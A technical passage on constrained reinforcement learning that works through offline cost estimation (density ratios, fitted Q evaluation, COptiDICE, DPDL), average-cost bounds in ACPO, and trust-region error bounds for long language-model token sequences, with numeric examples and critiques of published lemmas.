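In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm has a fixed dataset and cannot run any policy before delivering the final one. CPO measures the cost of each new policy and can correct an overshoot at the next update, but offline, an overshoot cannot be measured until deployment. The best policy may also be so far from the one that collected the data that bounds for small policy changes are vacuous. Offline methods therefore try to correct for the difference between the two policies' state distributions, and their accuracy depends on the number of samples.

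### The cost return as a weighted average

Let d^π(s, a) = d^π(s) π(a|s) be the discounted share of time that policy π spends in state s taking action a. The candidate's cost return is 1/(1−γ) times the sum of d^π'(s, a) c(s, a). Multiplying and dividing each term by the data's distribution d^μ gives

J_C(π') = 1/(1−γ) × E[ w(s, a) c(s, a) ], with w(s, a) = d^π'(s, a) / d^μ(s, a),

where the average runs over the data. The weight w is the density ratio, which measures how much more often the candidate visits a state-action pair than the data does. It corrects states and actions together, so the formula needs no error term for changed state visits.

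In the hazard-state example with γ = 0.9, suppose again that the data policy chooses "fast" with probability 0.05 and the candidate with probability 0.2:

| State and action | Share in the data | Share under the candidate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, "fast" | 0.048 | 0.169 | 3.54 |
| Normal, "slow" | 0.909 | 0.678 | 0.75 |
| Hazard | 0.043 | 0.153 | 3.54 |

Only the hazard state has a cost, so the candidate's true cost return is that state's share (0.0431) times its weight (3.54) times the factor of 10, which gives 1.525.

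The formula also gives a very simple bound. If costs are never negative and no weight exceeds W, then

J_C(π') ≤ W × J_C(μ).

If the data policy has a cost return of 5 and the limit is 25, every candidate whose weights are at most 5 is safe. The bound has no factor of 1/(1−γ)², and it is exact in the example because the only state with a cost has the largest weight. But W depends on the candidate's state distribution, which no one has observed.

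### Chi-squared divergence and sampling error

The larger the mean squared weight, the noisier the estimate can be. It is closely related to the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions,

χ² = Σ [d^π'(s, a) − d^μ(s, a)]² / d^μ(s, a).

Expanding the square gives three sums: Σ (d^π')²/d^μ, −2 Σ d^π' and Σ d^μ. The last two add up to −1, and the first is the average of w² over the data. Therefore

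E[w²] = 1 + χ².

In the example, the mean squared weight is 1.65, so χ² is 0.65. If each step costs at most c_max, the variance of w × c is at most c_max² (1 + χ²). With n independent draws from d^μ and exact weights, the standard error of the estimated cost return is then at most

c_max/(1−γ) × √( (1 + χ²)/n ).

For 1,000 draws this limit is 0.41. The actual standard error is lower, 0.23, because most draws have no cost. If the candidate policy had collected the data, the standard error would be 0.11. Because the policies differ, reaching the same standard error takes about four times as many draws.

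A safety check needs a limit on how far the estimate can fall below the truth. For any x ≥ 0, e^(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2. Applying this to the nonnegative terms w × c, and then using the standard Chernoff argument, shows that with probability at least 1 − θ,

J_C(π') ≤ estimate + c_max/(1−γ) × √( 2(1 + χ²) ln(1/θ)/n ).

The largest weight does not appear in the bound. A rare sample with a huge weight can push the estimate far above the true cost, but it affects the bound on underestimates only through the mean square.

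The next table compares this margin, at 95% confidence, with the stored-data error term in the replay bound that averages policy distance over states.

| Independent draws | Standard error | 95% margin from χ² | TV error term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 2.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.072 | 0.31 | 2.13 |
| 100,000 | 0.023 | 0.10 | 2.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.007 | 0.03 | 2.13 |

The TV term covers the change in visited states, so it stays at 2.13. The comparison favors the weighted estimate, though, because the other columns assume exact density ratios, while the TV term needs only the two policies' action probabilities and a valid ε_C.

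Chi-squared divergence can also replace TV distance in the bound on the surrogate's error. That error is 1/(1−γ) times the covariance, over the data's states, between the state density ratio and the candidate's expected cost advantage Ā. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, so

| error | ≤ 1/(1−γ) × √χ²_state × (standard deviation of Ā over the data),

where χ²_state compares only the state distributions. For the replay surrogate in the example, this gives 0.0904, which equals the true error, while the product bound gave 4.01. (With only two states, this bound is always exact.) The maximum ε_C has disappeared, and an algorithm can estimate the standard deviation of Ā from a batch, given accurate advantages. But χ²_state again requires the candidate's state distribution.

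An algorithm can look for the weights by using a balance condition. For every state s',

Σ_a' w(s', a') d^μ(s', a') = (1−γ) ρ0(s') + γ Σ_{s,a} w(s, a) d^μ(s, a) P(s'|s, a).

This is the equation for discounted state distributions from the proof of the cost bound, written in terms of the weights. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the method OptiDICE by imposing this equation at each state, with the weights as the unknowns. Any error in the resulting weights carries over to the cost estimate. If the weight of the hazard state is 10% too low, the estimated cost return is 0.15 too low on average, however many samples the algorithm has.

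### Fitted evaluation of costs

One can also avoid density ratios and learn the candidate's action values from the stored transitions. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced fitted Q evaluation (FQE) for this purpose. It starts from an arbitrary function Q_0 and fits each new function Q_k to the targets

y = c + γ Q_{k−1}(s', π'(s')),

where (s, a, c, s') is a stored transition and π'(s') is the action the candidate would take next. (For a candidate that randomizes, the target averages over its actions.) After K rounds, the average of Q_K over starting states and the candidate's first actions is the estimated cost return.

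Each regression minimizes its error on the data, while the candidate may spend its time elsewhere. Le and colleagues measure this mismatch with a concentrability coefficient. Let β(m) be the largest ratio between the state-action distribution that any sequence of policies can produce after m steps and the distribution of the data. The coefficient is the weighted average

β = (1−γ)² Σ_m m γ^(m−1) β(m), for m = 1, 2, 3, …

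In the hazard example, β is about 23, because some policy can be in the hazard state with certainty at a given step while only 4.3% of the data comes from that state. β is much larger than the candidate's own largest ratio, 3.5, because it covers every possible policy, not just the one under evaluation.

The theorem states that, with high probability,

| J_C(π') − estimate | ≤ √γ/(1−γ)^(3/2) × [ √β (2e + ε) + 2γ^(K/2) C_max/√(1−γ) ].

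Here e measures how badly the chosen function class can fail to represent the regression targets, ε is an error that shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and C_max is the largest possible cost return. The last term comes from stopping after K rounds.

At γ = 0.9, the factor in front of ε is 30, and including √β raises it to about 145, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.5 requires an ε of about 0.0035. The appendix of *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* gives an explicit formula for the sample size, whose main factor is 5,136 × C_max⁴/ε². For a table with one value for each of the three state-action pairs, the formula requires more than 300 trillion transitions at 95% confidence.

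The example actually needs only one sample of each state-action pair, because its transitions are deterministic. With those three transitions, FQE comes within about 0.01 of the true cost after 50 rounds. The theorem is useful for identifying what affects the error (coverage, the function class and sample size), but not for certifying a particular cost.

### From evaluation to a constrained policy

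Le and colleagues use FQE inside an iterative search. In each round, the algorithm learns a policy for an objective that includes weighted costs, estimates that policy's costs with FQE and adjusts the weights. The search returns a mixture, which picks one of the learned policies at random before each run and follows it throughout. The constraint applies to the mixture's average cost, so an even mixture of a policy with cost 0 and one with cost 50 satisfies a limit of 25, although half of the runs follow the policy that exceeds it.

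The printed guarantee allows the mixture to exceed the limit by the FQE error plus

2(V_max + ω)/B, with V_max = C_max + B × G_max.

B is the largest allowed total cost weight, ω is the tolerance for stopping the search, and C_max and G_max are the largest possible values of the main objective and the constraint cost. Le and colleagues conclude that a large B makes the violation small. But this expression, as printed, never falls below 2 × G_max, so the bound is vacuous for every B. The problem comes from an unnecessary step at the end of the proof. An earlier lemma uses C_max instead of V_max, which gives an excess of 2(C_max + ω)/B that shrinks as B grows. The required sample size still contains V_max⁴, so when B is large, doubling B multiplies the data requirement by about 16.

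The proof also assumes that each regression target is fixed in advance, but the algorithm computes the target from a function fitted to the same data. The algorithm learns the policies from those data too. A policy whose constraint cost looks low because of chance variation in the dataset is therefore more likely to enter the mixture, and FQE then evaluates it on the same data.

The experiments were more encouraging than the theorem. In FrozenLake, an 8-by-8 grid with holes, the dataset held 5,000 trajectories from a deliberately imperfect policy. The rate of falling into a hole was limited to 0.1, about 75% of the data policy's rate, and the learned policies always met this limit in tests. The second task was a car-racing game with pixels as its only input and a dataset of about 94,000 transitions. Braking and distance from the center of the lane were each limited to 75% of their values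 under a policy trained without constraints. The mixture exceeded the braking limit in early rounds but ended within both limits.

Le and colleagues also compared FQE with three estimators based on importance weights, using 30 random subsets of the data at each size. FQE was about as accurate as the best of them in FrozenLake and much more accurate in the racing game.

### COptiDICE: a worst case near the data

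Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, search over density ratios instead of policies. Their objective is the expected reward minus a penalty on the distance from the data:

maximize E[r(s, a)] − α D_f(d||d^μ),

subject to the cost limit and the balance condition, with the average over the candidate's distribution d. D_f is the average over the data of f(w), where f is a convex function. With f(w) = ½(w − 1)², for example, the penalty is α/2 times the chi-squared divergence, so it directly discourages weights that would make the cost estimate noisy.

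For this choice of f, the best weights are

w(s, a) = max(0, 1 + e(s, a)/α),

where e is an advantage computed from the reward minus the weighted cost. If e is 0.5, the weight is 1.5 at α = 1 and 3 at α = 0.25. An action with e = −0.5 gets a weight of 0.5 at α = 1 and disappears from the policy at α = 0.25. A smaller α therefore gives more reward on paper and a less reliable estimate.

The simplest version of the method requires the estimated cost, the average of w × c, to be within the limit. Lee and colleagues found that this often leads to violations in the real environment, so COptiDICE constrains a pessimistic estimate instead. This estimate is the largest average of w × c that any distribution over the stored samples can give while staying within a KL divergence ε of the data and satisfying the balance condition.

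In the hazard example with 1,000 samples, suppose ε is 0.0038 and the shares in the dataset equal their expected values. Without the balance condition, the worst distribution raises the share of hazard samples from 4.3% to 6.2%, and the pessimistic cost return is 2.20. Because the transitions are deterministic and the weights are exact, only the original shares satisfy the balance condition, so imposing it keeps the estimate at 1.525. In an environment with random transitions, the worst distribution can also change the transition frequencies.

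The value 0.0038 follows a rule from CoinDICE, an earlier method for confidence intervals, which sets ε to a chi-squared quantile divided by the number of samples. CoinDICE's guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples and relies on a search over the weights. COptiDICE keeps the weights fixed to save computation and treats ε as a tuned parameter. Its "upper bound" therefore does not cover errors in the weights and has no confidence level.

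The neural-network version of *COptiDICE* adds an error that lowers the pessimistic cost estimate, which is the unsafe direction. The estimate contains the logarithm of an average over the whole dataset, and this version replaces the full average with averages over batches of around 1,024 samples. Since the logarithm is concave, the mean of the batch logarithms is at most the logarithm of the full average. Lee and colleagues report that this approximation nevertheless worked well in practice.

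### Tests with safe and unsafe data

Lee and colleagues generated 10,000 small random CMDPs, each with a limit of 0.1 on the average discounted cost per step. The data policy had a cost of either 0.09 or 0.11, and the datasets ranged from 10 to 2,000 trajectories.

One comparison method estimated the transition probabilities by counting and then solved the resulting CMDP exactly. With small datasets, it violated the cost limit severely even when the policy that collected the data was safe, and it earned less reward than that policy. The exact solver favors state-action pairs that look good because of a few lucky samples.

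Another comparison method, C-SPIBB, adds a cost weight to baseline bootstrapping, which lets the new policy change an action's probability only if the action occurs often enough in the data. For rare actions, the new policy copies the probability from the baseline, which is the data policy. If "fast" is rare in the hazard example, its probability stays at 0.05 whatever the estimates are. This keeps density ratios near 1 where there is little data.

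When the data policy was safe, C-SPIBB and the simple version of COptiDICE improved on it and complied with the limit better than the exact solver, but not reliably. When the data policy was unsafe, both violated the limit severely. Staying close to a policy that breaks the limit does not prevent violations, and copying its rare actions can preserve the behavior that causes the cost. The full COptiDICE generally met the limit in both settings but gave up reward when the dataset was very small. These results are mean costs over the 10,000 runs, so they do not show how often individual learned policies exceeded the limit.

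The methods ranked similarly on simulated-robot tasks, with five runs per setting. When 80% of the stored trajectories satisfied the constraint, imitating the data was generally safe but earned little reward. The simple version of COptiDICE often violated the constraint, while the full version complied better and earned much more reward than imitation. Reducing the share of safe trajectories to 50% and 20% raised the rewards and costs of all methods. The full version remained the most robust, and a larger ε made it more cautious.

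### How much data any algorithm needs

Le and colleagues' coefficient β requires data that cover every policy, and a dataset from one careful operator will not cover them all. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) requires data that cover only one optimal policy. Its single-policy concentrability coefficient C* is essentially the largest density ratio between that policy and the data. A second condition limits the sum of the density ratios over all state-action pairs to N × C*, where N is the number of state-action pairs or the number of states plus the number of constraints, whichever is smaller.

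The second condition uses the fact that a CMDP always has a sparse optimal policy. The problem is a linear program with one equation per state and one inequality per constraint, so it has an optimal solution that uses at most |S| + I state-action pairs. With 1,000 states, 20 actions and one constraint, that is at most 1,001 of the 20,000 pairs.

In the hazard example, suppose the cost limit is 1.525 and choosing "fast" more often brings more reward. The candidate is then the optimal policy, and C* is 3.5, compared with 23 under Le and colleagues' definition.

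Chen and colleagues prove that any offline algorithm needs, in the worst case, a number of samples of order

N × C* / ( (1−γ)³ ε² )

to find a policy within ε of the best one. Their own algorithm, DPDL, needs at most 1/(1−γ) times as many, up to logarithmic factors. With N = 3, C* = 3.5, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about one million. The theorem leaves out constants, so this number mainly shows how the requirement grows: it quadruples when ε is halved and rises a thousandfold when γ goes from 0.9 to 0.99. With exact density ratios, the earlier standard error implies a sample size that grows only with 1/(1−γ)². The additional power reflects the need to learn the transitions, which exact ratios already take into account.

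DPDL searches only among policies whose density ratios are at most a chosen number ψ. This "deviation control" limits the variance and excludes any action that never occurs in the data. In the hazard example with ψ = 2, a policy can choose "fast" with probability at most 0.105, which gives a cost return of 0.86, exactly twice that of the data policy. DPDL needs an upper limit on C* in advance, but Chen and colleagues provide an adaptive version for cases where no such limit is known.

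DPDL also guarantees zero constraint violation with high probability, which trust-region methods cannot do in practice. It does so by tightening the constraint by a margin κ that exceeds the estimation error. This reduces reward by an amount proportional to κ/φ, where φ is the margin by which some policy is known to stay within the limits. If φ is zero, even the safest policy lies on the limit, so the constraint cannot be tightened. Chen and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can guarantee zero violation unless φ is positive.

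The theorem applies to finite sets of states and actions and assumes independent samples. Real datasets consist of trajectories, in which neighboring steps resemble each other. For a single long trajectory, the number of samples required is multiplied by the square of the mixing time, which is the number of steps after which the current state depends little on the starting state. A mixing time of 100 steps multiplies the requirement by 10,000.

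### A separate test before deployment

High-confidence policy improvement splits the dataset to avoid choosing and testing a policy on the same data. The algorithm chooses a candidate policy with one part and uses the other only to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost. It accepts the candidate if this bound is at most b and otherwise keeps the existing policy.

Without the split, the stated confidence level no longer holds. Suppose an algorithm considers 20 policies whose true costs are all slightly above the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, and an algorithm that searches for policies with low estimated costs will tend to find it. Requiring 99.75% confidence from each test would restore 95% confidence overall, but the margin would be 1.41 times as wide.

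In the hazard example with a limit of 2, suppose the dataset contains 10,000 independent samples and the algorithm reserves half for the test. The chi-squared margin for 5,000 samples is 0.44, so the upper bound on the candidate's cost averages 1.97. The candidate passes only about 62% of the time, even though its true cost of 1.525 is well within the limit. With 1,000 test samples, the bound would average 2.52, and the algorithm would almost always keep the old policy.

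These numbers again assume exact density ratios. The test could instead weight whole trajectories, which requires no knowledge of the transitions. But every decision in the normal state multiplies the mean squared weight by 1.47. After 50 decisions it is about 260 million, compared with a mean squared density ratio of 1.65. With trajectory weights, the test is still valid but almost never approves a substantial change.

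### Actions missing from the data

If the data policy never chooses "fast", the dataset contains only "slow" steps with no cost. The density ratio for "fast" is infinite, and so are the chi-squared divergence and β. (Le and colleagues write that β is finite in every finite environment, but this requires data on every state-action pair that a policy can reach, as their own appendix implies.)

FQE still produces a number in this case. Let q be the value that the fitted function assigns to the unseen action "fast" in the normal state. Solving the remaining equation gives an estimated cost return of 0.714 × q for the candidate. The correct q is 2.14, which gives 1.525. If q is 0, the estimate is 0, and if q is 9, the estimate is 6.4. All three values of q fit the data perfectly, so the estimate depends entirely on how the neural network extrapolates.

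An action that is merely rare can be more misleading. Suppose the data policy chooses "fast" once in 1,000 decisions. The weight of the hazard state is then 170, and a dataset of 1,000 independent draws has a 41% chance of containing no visits to it. If there are no visits, the estimated cost and its sample standard error are both zero. COptiDICE's pessimistic estimate is also zero for every ε, because reweighting samples that all have zero cost still gives zero. With no visits in 1,000 draws, the 95% upper confidence bound on the hazard state's share of the data distribution is 0.3%. Multiplying this by 170 and by 10 gives an upper bound of 5.1 on the cost return, which is vacuous because no policy in the example can exceed 4.74.

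A dataset can contain every action in the states it visits and still never reach a state that incurs a cost. Le and colleagues describe a "combination lock", a chain of states in which one action moves forward and the other returns to the start. Suppose the chain has 20 states, the only cost is in the last one, and the data policy moves forward half the time. A candidate policy that always moves forward has a single-step ratio of only 2, but the data policy needs 19 forward moves in a row to reach the cost, which happens on average once in 524,288 attempts.

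Missing actions do not bias an estimate when they contribute nothing to the quantity being estimated. For one-step decisions, Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024) prove in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* that an importance-weighted estimate stays unbiased if every missing action has zero reward. The same argument works for costs. In longer runs, zero immediate cost is not enough, since "fast" has zero immediate cost but leads to the hazard state.

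Their paper designs policies for collecting new data, which would directly fill a gap in coverage. In the one-step case, the collecting policy minimizes the variance of the reward estimate while keeping its expected cost in each state to at most 1 + ε times the target policy's cost. Because that limit is relative, the collecting policy may be as dangerous as the target policy if the target policy is dangerous. With a fixed dataset, an algorithm cannot collect new data, but it can either exclude the missing actions, as DPDL does, or rely on outside knowledge of their costs.

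## Long horizons: average costs and long token sequences

The error terms of CPO and its successors contain the factor 1/(1−γ)². The horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps whose costs matter, so doubling it quadruples the error term for the same ε_C and policy distance. The horizon becomes too long for the standard bound when a constraint limits the long-run average cost or when a language model writes thousands of words.

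### Why the horizon counts twice

The reason is easiest to see in an episode of T steps with a total cost between 0 and 1. Suppose two policies differ by a TV distance of at most ε in every state. At each step, the candidate's expected cost advantage is then at most 2ε in absolute value. By step t the candidate has had t−1 chances to act differently, so the TV distance between the two policies' distributions over states at that step is at most (t−1)ε. The surrogate's error at step t is at most twice the product of these numbers, and adding up all steps gives

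4ε² × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (T−1)) = 2T(T−1)ε².

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this the classical bound in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. One factor of T comes from the number of steps that contribute an error, and the other from how far the visited states have drifted by a typical step. The two factors of 1/(1−γ) in the discounted bound have the same origins.

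The quadratic growth is not just an artifact of the proof. Suppose an episode costs 1 if the agent makes at least one mistake and 0 otherwise. The current policy makes a mistake with probability 0.0001 at each step, and the candidate policy with probability 0.0002.

| Steps | True cost of the candidate | Surrogate cost | Error of the surrogate | Classical bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
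| 100 | 0.0198 | 0.0199 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.0044 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.865 | 1.000 | 0.135 | 2.0 |

From 100 to 1,000 steps, the true error grows about 90-fold, which is close to quadratic growth. Beyond 1,000 steps, it grows more slowly because the cost cannot exceed 1, while the bound keeps growing at the same rate as before.

### Constraints on average cost

Some machines run without a natural end, and their operators care about the long-run average cost per step. This average is the limit of (1−γ)J_C(π) as γ approaches 1. Multiplying the discounted cost bound by 1−γ leaves an error term of 2γε_C/(1−γ) × E[TV(s)], which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. *ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024) therefore derives a separate bound for average costs.

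From here to the end of the discussion of ACPO, J_C(π) means the average cost per step and d^π means the long-run share of time in each state. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) measures how much an action raises the total future cost, after subtracting J_C(π) from the cost of every step. The performance-difference identity then becomes

J_C(π') − J_C(π) = E[A_C(s, a)], with s from d^π' and a from π'.

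As in the discounted proof, replacing d^π' with d^π causes an error of at most 2ε_C times the TV distance between these two long-run distributions. No horizon appears so far, and the remaining step is to bound this distance.

Suppose a robot is either in a work area, where every step costs 1, or at a dock, where steps are free. From the dock, it returns to the work area with probability 0.1 at each step. In the work area, "leave" always takes it to the dock, while "stay" takes it there with probability 0.01. Under the current policy, the robot chooses "leave" with probability 0.1 and spends 47.8% of its time in the work area. Under a candidate policy that never chooses "leave", it spends 90.9% of its time there.

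If a small change moves some probability from the dock to the work area, 89% of that displacement remains after one step under the candidate, 79% after two steps, and so on. The total effect is 1 + 0.89 + 0.89² + … = 1/0.11, or 9.1 times the initial displacement. The discounted proof uses γ in place of 0.89, so at γ = 0.999 it multiplies the displacement by up to 1,000. The number 0.89 is an eigenvalue λ of the candidate's transition matrix. An eigenvalue close to 1 means the chain mixes slowly, so the starting state affects the state distribution for many steps.

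### The lemma and a correction

Agnihotri and colleagues state the relation as

TV(d^π', d^π) ≤ σ* × E[TV(s)], with s from d^π,

where σ* is the largest value of 1/√(1−λ) over all policies and all eigenvalues λ other than 1. Their cost bound follows directly:

J_C(π') ≤ J_C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)] + 2σ* ε_C × E[TV(s)].

The square root in σ* makes the lemma false. In the robot example, σ* is 1/√0.11, or 3.0, and the average TV distance between the policies is 0.0478, so by the lemma the long-run distributions differ by at most 0.144. They actually differ by 0.431. In a two-state chain, the multiplier has to be 1/(1−λ), the sum of the geometric series, which is 9.1 here.

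The error carries over to the cost bound. The next table compares the printed bound with a corrected one that uses 9.1, and with the discounted bound at γ = 0.999, converted to cost per step.

| Candidate's probability of "leave" | True average cost | Surrogate | Printed bound | Corrected bound | Discounted bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.5023 | 0.5011 | 0.5025 | 0.5053 | about 0.95 |
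| 0 | 0.909 | 0.705 | 0.842 | 1.117 | about 46 |

For the large change, the printed bound is below the true cost, so an algorithm that used it could accept this candidate under a limit of 0.85. The corrected bound is valid but vacuous, since no average cost here can exceed 1. For the small change, the corrected bound is within 0.003 of the true cost, which shows that a measure of mixing can replace the discount factor and give a far tighter bound.

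An earlier lemma by Zhang and Ross, which ACPO was meant to improve on, uses Kemeny's constant instead of σ*. This constant is the expected number of steps to reach a state drawn at random from the long-run distribution. It is 10.1 for the candidate that never leaves, so the lemma gives a valid limit of 0.483 on the true difference of 0.431.

### When slow mixing removes the advantage

The advantage over the discounted bound depends on how quickly the starting state stops affecting where the robot is. If the robot returned from the dock with probability 0.001 and "stay" ended its work with the same probability, the multiplier would be 500. If some policy never moved the robot between the two places in either direction, λ would be 1 and the bound would be infinite. Agnihotri and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the robot keeps reaching every state under every policy.

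Slow mixing can also raise the bound through ε_C. When a robot takes a long time to leave the work area, one step into it leads to many steps that incur cost, so the cost advantages are large. The mixing time can therefore enter the error term twice, much as the discount horizon does.

σ* is also a maximum over all policies, including ones the algorithm would never evaluate. Computing it requires the transition matrix under each policy, and a learning algorithm for a simulated robot does not have these matrices.

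### ACPO's update and its tests

The ACPO update has the same form as CPO's, including the trust region δ, but uses long-run averages in place of discounted returns. For the worst case, Agnihotri and colleagues give

J_C(π') ≤ b + √(2(δ + V)) σ ε_C,

where σ is the mixing constant of the new policy and V is the square of the current policy's excess over the limit. The term V is unnecessary, because any solution of the update problem already has a KL divergence of at most δ.

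With the experiments' δ of 0.0001 and the corrected multiplier of 9.1, the average-cost guarantee would permit an excess of 0.13 ε_C per step, compared with 14 ε_C per step under CPO's guarantee at γ = 0.999 and the same δ. Even with ε_C at 0.47, its value for the large change in the example, the excess would be at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. A worst-case guarantee can therefore be useful in a fast-mixing environment if the environment's mixing constant is known.

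Agnihotri and colleagues tested ACPO with five runs per task. The tasks included Gather and Circle with a point mass and a simulated ant, and two larger tasks, Grid and Bottleneck. For comparison, they ran CPO with γ = 0.999. ACPO's average reward was 52.5% higher than CPO's in Point-Gather and 41.1% higher in Ant-Gather, and it did not violate the constraints more. ACPO's cost stayed almost exactly at the limit in the simplest tasks but exceeded it more in Grid and Bottleneck.

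The comparison scores every method by average reward, although CPO optimizes discounted reward. Part of ACPO's lead may therefore come from training on the metric used for scoring, so the results do not isolate the effect of the new bound. Like CPO, the practical version of ACPO drops the error term, estimates the advantages with a neural network and relies on a line search.

### A small mismatch at every token

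A language model generates text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It fits the framework of the earlier sections if the state is the prompt plus all tokens so far and each action adds a token. During reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a scoring rule rates each complete response, and the algorithm updates the model to raise the expected score.

The policy μ that generates the responses usually differs a little from the policy π' that the algorithm trains. Even when the parameters are identical, generation and training run in separate programs that round numbers differently. In models that send each token through a few selected subnetworks, a rounding difference can change which subnetworks are selected. Li and colleagues describe cases where this change moves a token's probability from 0.9 to about 0.001. The training program may also have updated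 the parameters since the response was generated.

The policies μ and π' usually differ very little at each token, but a response can contain thousands of tokens, and there is no discounting. Let ε be the largest TV distance between the two policies at any token and δ the largest KL divergence KL(μ||π'). For scores between 0 and 1, the classical bound on the error is 2T(T−1)ε². By Pinsker's inequality, ε² is at most δ/2, so this bound is at most T(T−1)δ. With T = 4,096 and δ = 0.0001, T(T−1)δ is about 1,677, although no score exceeds 1.

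### From T² to T^(3/2) and T

Li and colleagues tighten the factor for the drift in visited states. The classical proof adds a TV distance for every earlier token, which gives up to (t−1)√(δ/2) at token t. KL divergences along a sequence add up exactly, however, so the divergence between the two distributions over the first t−1 tokens is at most (t−1)δ. Applying Pinsker's inequality once to this total gives a drift of at most

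√((t−1)δ/2).

The drift now grows with the square root of the length. At token 4,096 and δ = 0.0001 it is at most 0.45, while the classical sum gives 29, which is impossible for a TV distance. Multiplying by the other factor, 4√(δ/2), and adding up all tokens gives the bound

(4/3) × T^(3/2) × δ.

Another version uses a single limit on the drift for all tokens. Let D_KL be the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over complete responses, which is the expected sum of the token divergences. The drift at any token is then at most √(D_KL/2), and the error is at most

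2T √(δ × D_KL).

If D_TV is the TV distance between the distributions over complete responses, the error is also at most 4Tε × D_TV. These bounds grow linearly with T only if D_KL or D_TV stays fixed. If every token has the same divergence δ, then D_KL is Tδ and the bound that uses D_KL becomes 2T^(3/2)δ, which is looser than the previous bound.

Li and colleagues compare the bounds for 4,096 tokens. The first column of numbers assumes δ = 0.0001 and D_KL = 0.01. The second also assumes that the TV distances are known directly, with ε = 0.005 and D_TV = 0.05.

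| Bound | KL only | KL and TV |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, T² | 1,677 | 839 |
| Classical with each drift capped at 1 | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| T^(3/2), from KL | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| T^(3/2), from TV and KL | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| T, from KL | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| T, from TV | 8.2 | 4.1 |

Another bound in the paper replaces the largest TV distance ε in one factor with the average distance at each position. It gives 35.0 and 24.7 when the divergence is the same everywhere, and it is tighter when large differences occur at only a few positions.

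The drop from 35.0 to 8.2 depends on the assumed D_KL. A total of 0.01 over 4,096 tokens averages 0.0000024 per token, about 41 times smaller than the maximum. If every token were at the maximum, the linear bound would be 52.

### Testing the claim of a non-vacuous bound

Li and colleagues call 1,677 vacuous because the largest reward is 1, and they describe their own result as "the first non-vacuous monotonic improvement guarantees" for long sequences. By their standard, every number in the table is vacuous. An error limit of 4.1 can prove an improvement only if the surrogate predicts a gain above 4.1. The true gain is at most 1, so that prediction would be too high by more than 3.

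The bound in their proof is also loose by a factor of 2. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the expected advantage of the new policy is at most ε in absolute value, not 2ε, because only the spread of the possible scores matters. This halves every entry, but the smallest is still about 2.

The following thresholds show how small the largest token divergence δ must be for a 4,096-token response. The last row keeps D_KL at 100 times δ, as in the paper's example.

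| Bound from KL | δ for an error of at most 1 | δ for an error of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| T² | 6.0×10⁻⁸ | 6.0×10⁻⁹ |
| T^(3/2) | 2.9×10⁻⁶ | 2.9×10⁻⁷ |
| T | 1.2×10⁻⁵ | 1.2×10⁻⁶ |

At δ = 0.0001, the T^(3/2) bound is below 1 only for responses shorter than about 383 tokens, compared with 100 tokens for the classical bound.

A bound can be useful for long responses when the TV distance is much smaller than √(δ/2), the upper limit from Pinsker's inequality. In the earlier example with rare mistakes, the TV distance between the policies is 0.0001 at every step, while √(δ/2) is 0.0039. For 4,096 steps, the T^(3/2) bound from KL alone is 10.7, the classical bound from TV is 0.34, and the best combination of the two routes gives 0.26. The true error is 0.049.

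### Costs of whole responses

Li and colleagues prove their bounds for rewards, but the proof needs only a score between 0 and 1. The score could therefore also be a cost, such as 1 if a response contains dangerous instructions and 0 otherwise. If B is any of the error bounds above, then

J_C(π') ≤ J_C(μ) + E[ C × Σ_t (π'(a_t|s_t)/μ(a_t|s_t) − 1) ] + B,

where the average runs over responses from μ and C is the cost of the response. This extension to costs is an inference from the proof, not a result that Li and colleagues state.

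For costs of this kind, a much simpler bound is often better. The expected value of a score between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than the TV distance between the two distributions over complete responses. Therefore

J_C(π') ≤ J_C(μ) + D_TV ≤ J_C(μ) + √(D_KL/2).

With the values assumed in the table, the cost can rise by at most 0.05, or by at most 0.071 if only D_KL is known. If 2% of the responses from μ break a rule and the limit is 10%, either bound is enough to prove that the trained policy complies. Under the same assumptions, the error bounds of 4.1 and 8.2 are too large to prove this.

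In the example with rare mistakes and 4,096 steps, the true cost is 0.56. The surrogate plus the best error bound gives 0.87. The simple bound gives 0.59 with the KL divergence and equals the true cost with the TV distance.

The simple bound suits a cost limit because it only has to rule out a large rise in cost. It cannot prove that a reward has improved, because it allows a change in either direction. It also requires a very small total divergence. For a margin of 0.05, D_KL can be at most 0.005, which averages 0.0000012 per token in a 4,096-token response.

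### Average and maximum divergence

The bounds in the table all use the largest divergence at any token. Li and colleagues show that a small average divergence places no limit on this maximum (Proposition 3.10). Suppose the two policies agree everywhere except after one particular beginning of a response, which occurs with probability p, and have a KL divergence of 1 there. The maximum is 1, but the expected total divergence is p, which can be arbitrarily small.

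A small average still limits how much the expected cost can change. In the same example, the policies can produce different responses only after that rare beginning, so the expected cost changes by at most p. The simple bound above uses this fact and requires only D_KL, which an algorithm can estimate from sampled responses.

In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also derive a bound that needs no maximum. For scores of at most 1, it limits the surrogate's error to 4S, where S is the expected sum of the TV distances over all tokens. But the surrogate gain is never more than 2S, so the bound can never prove an improvement. For a cost between 0 and 1, the bound is weaker than the limit J_C(μ) + S.

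### Masking whole responses

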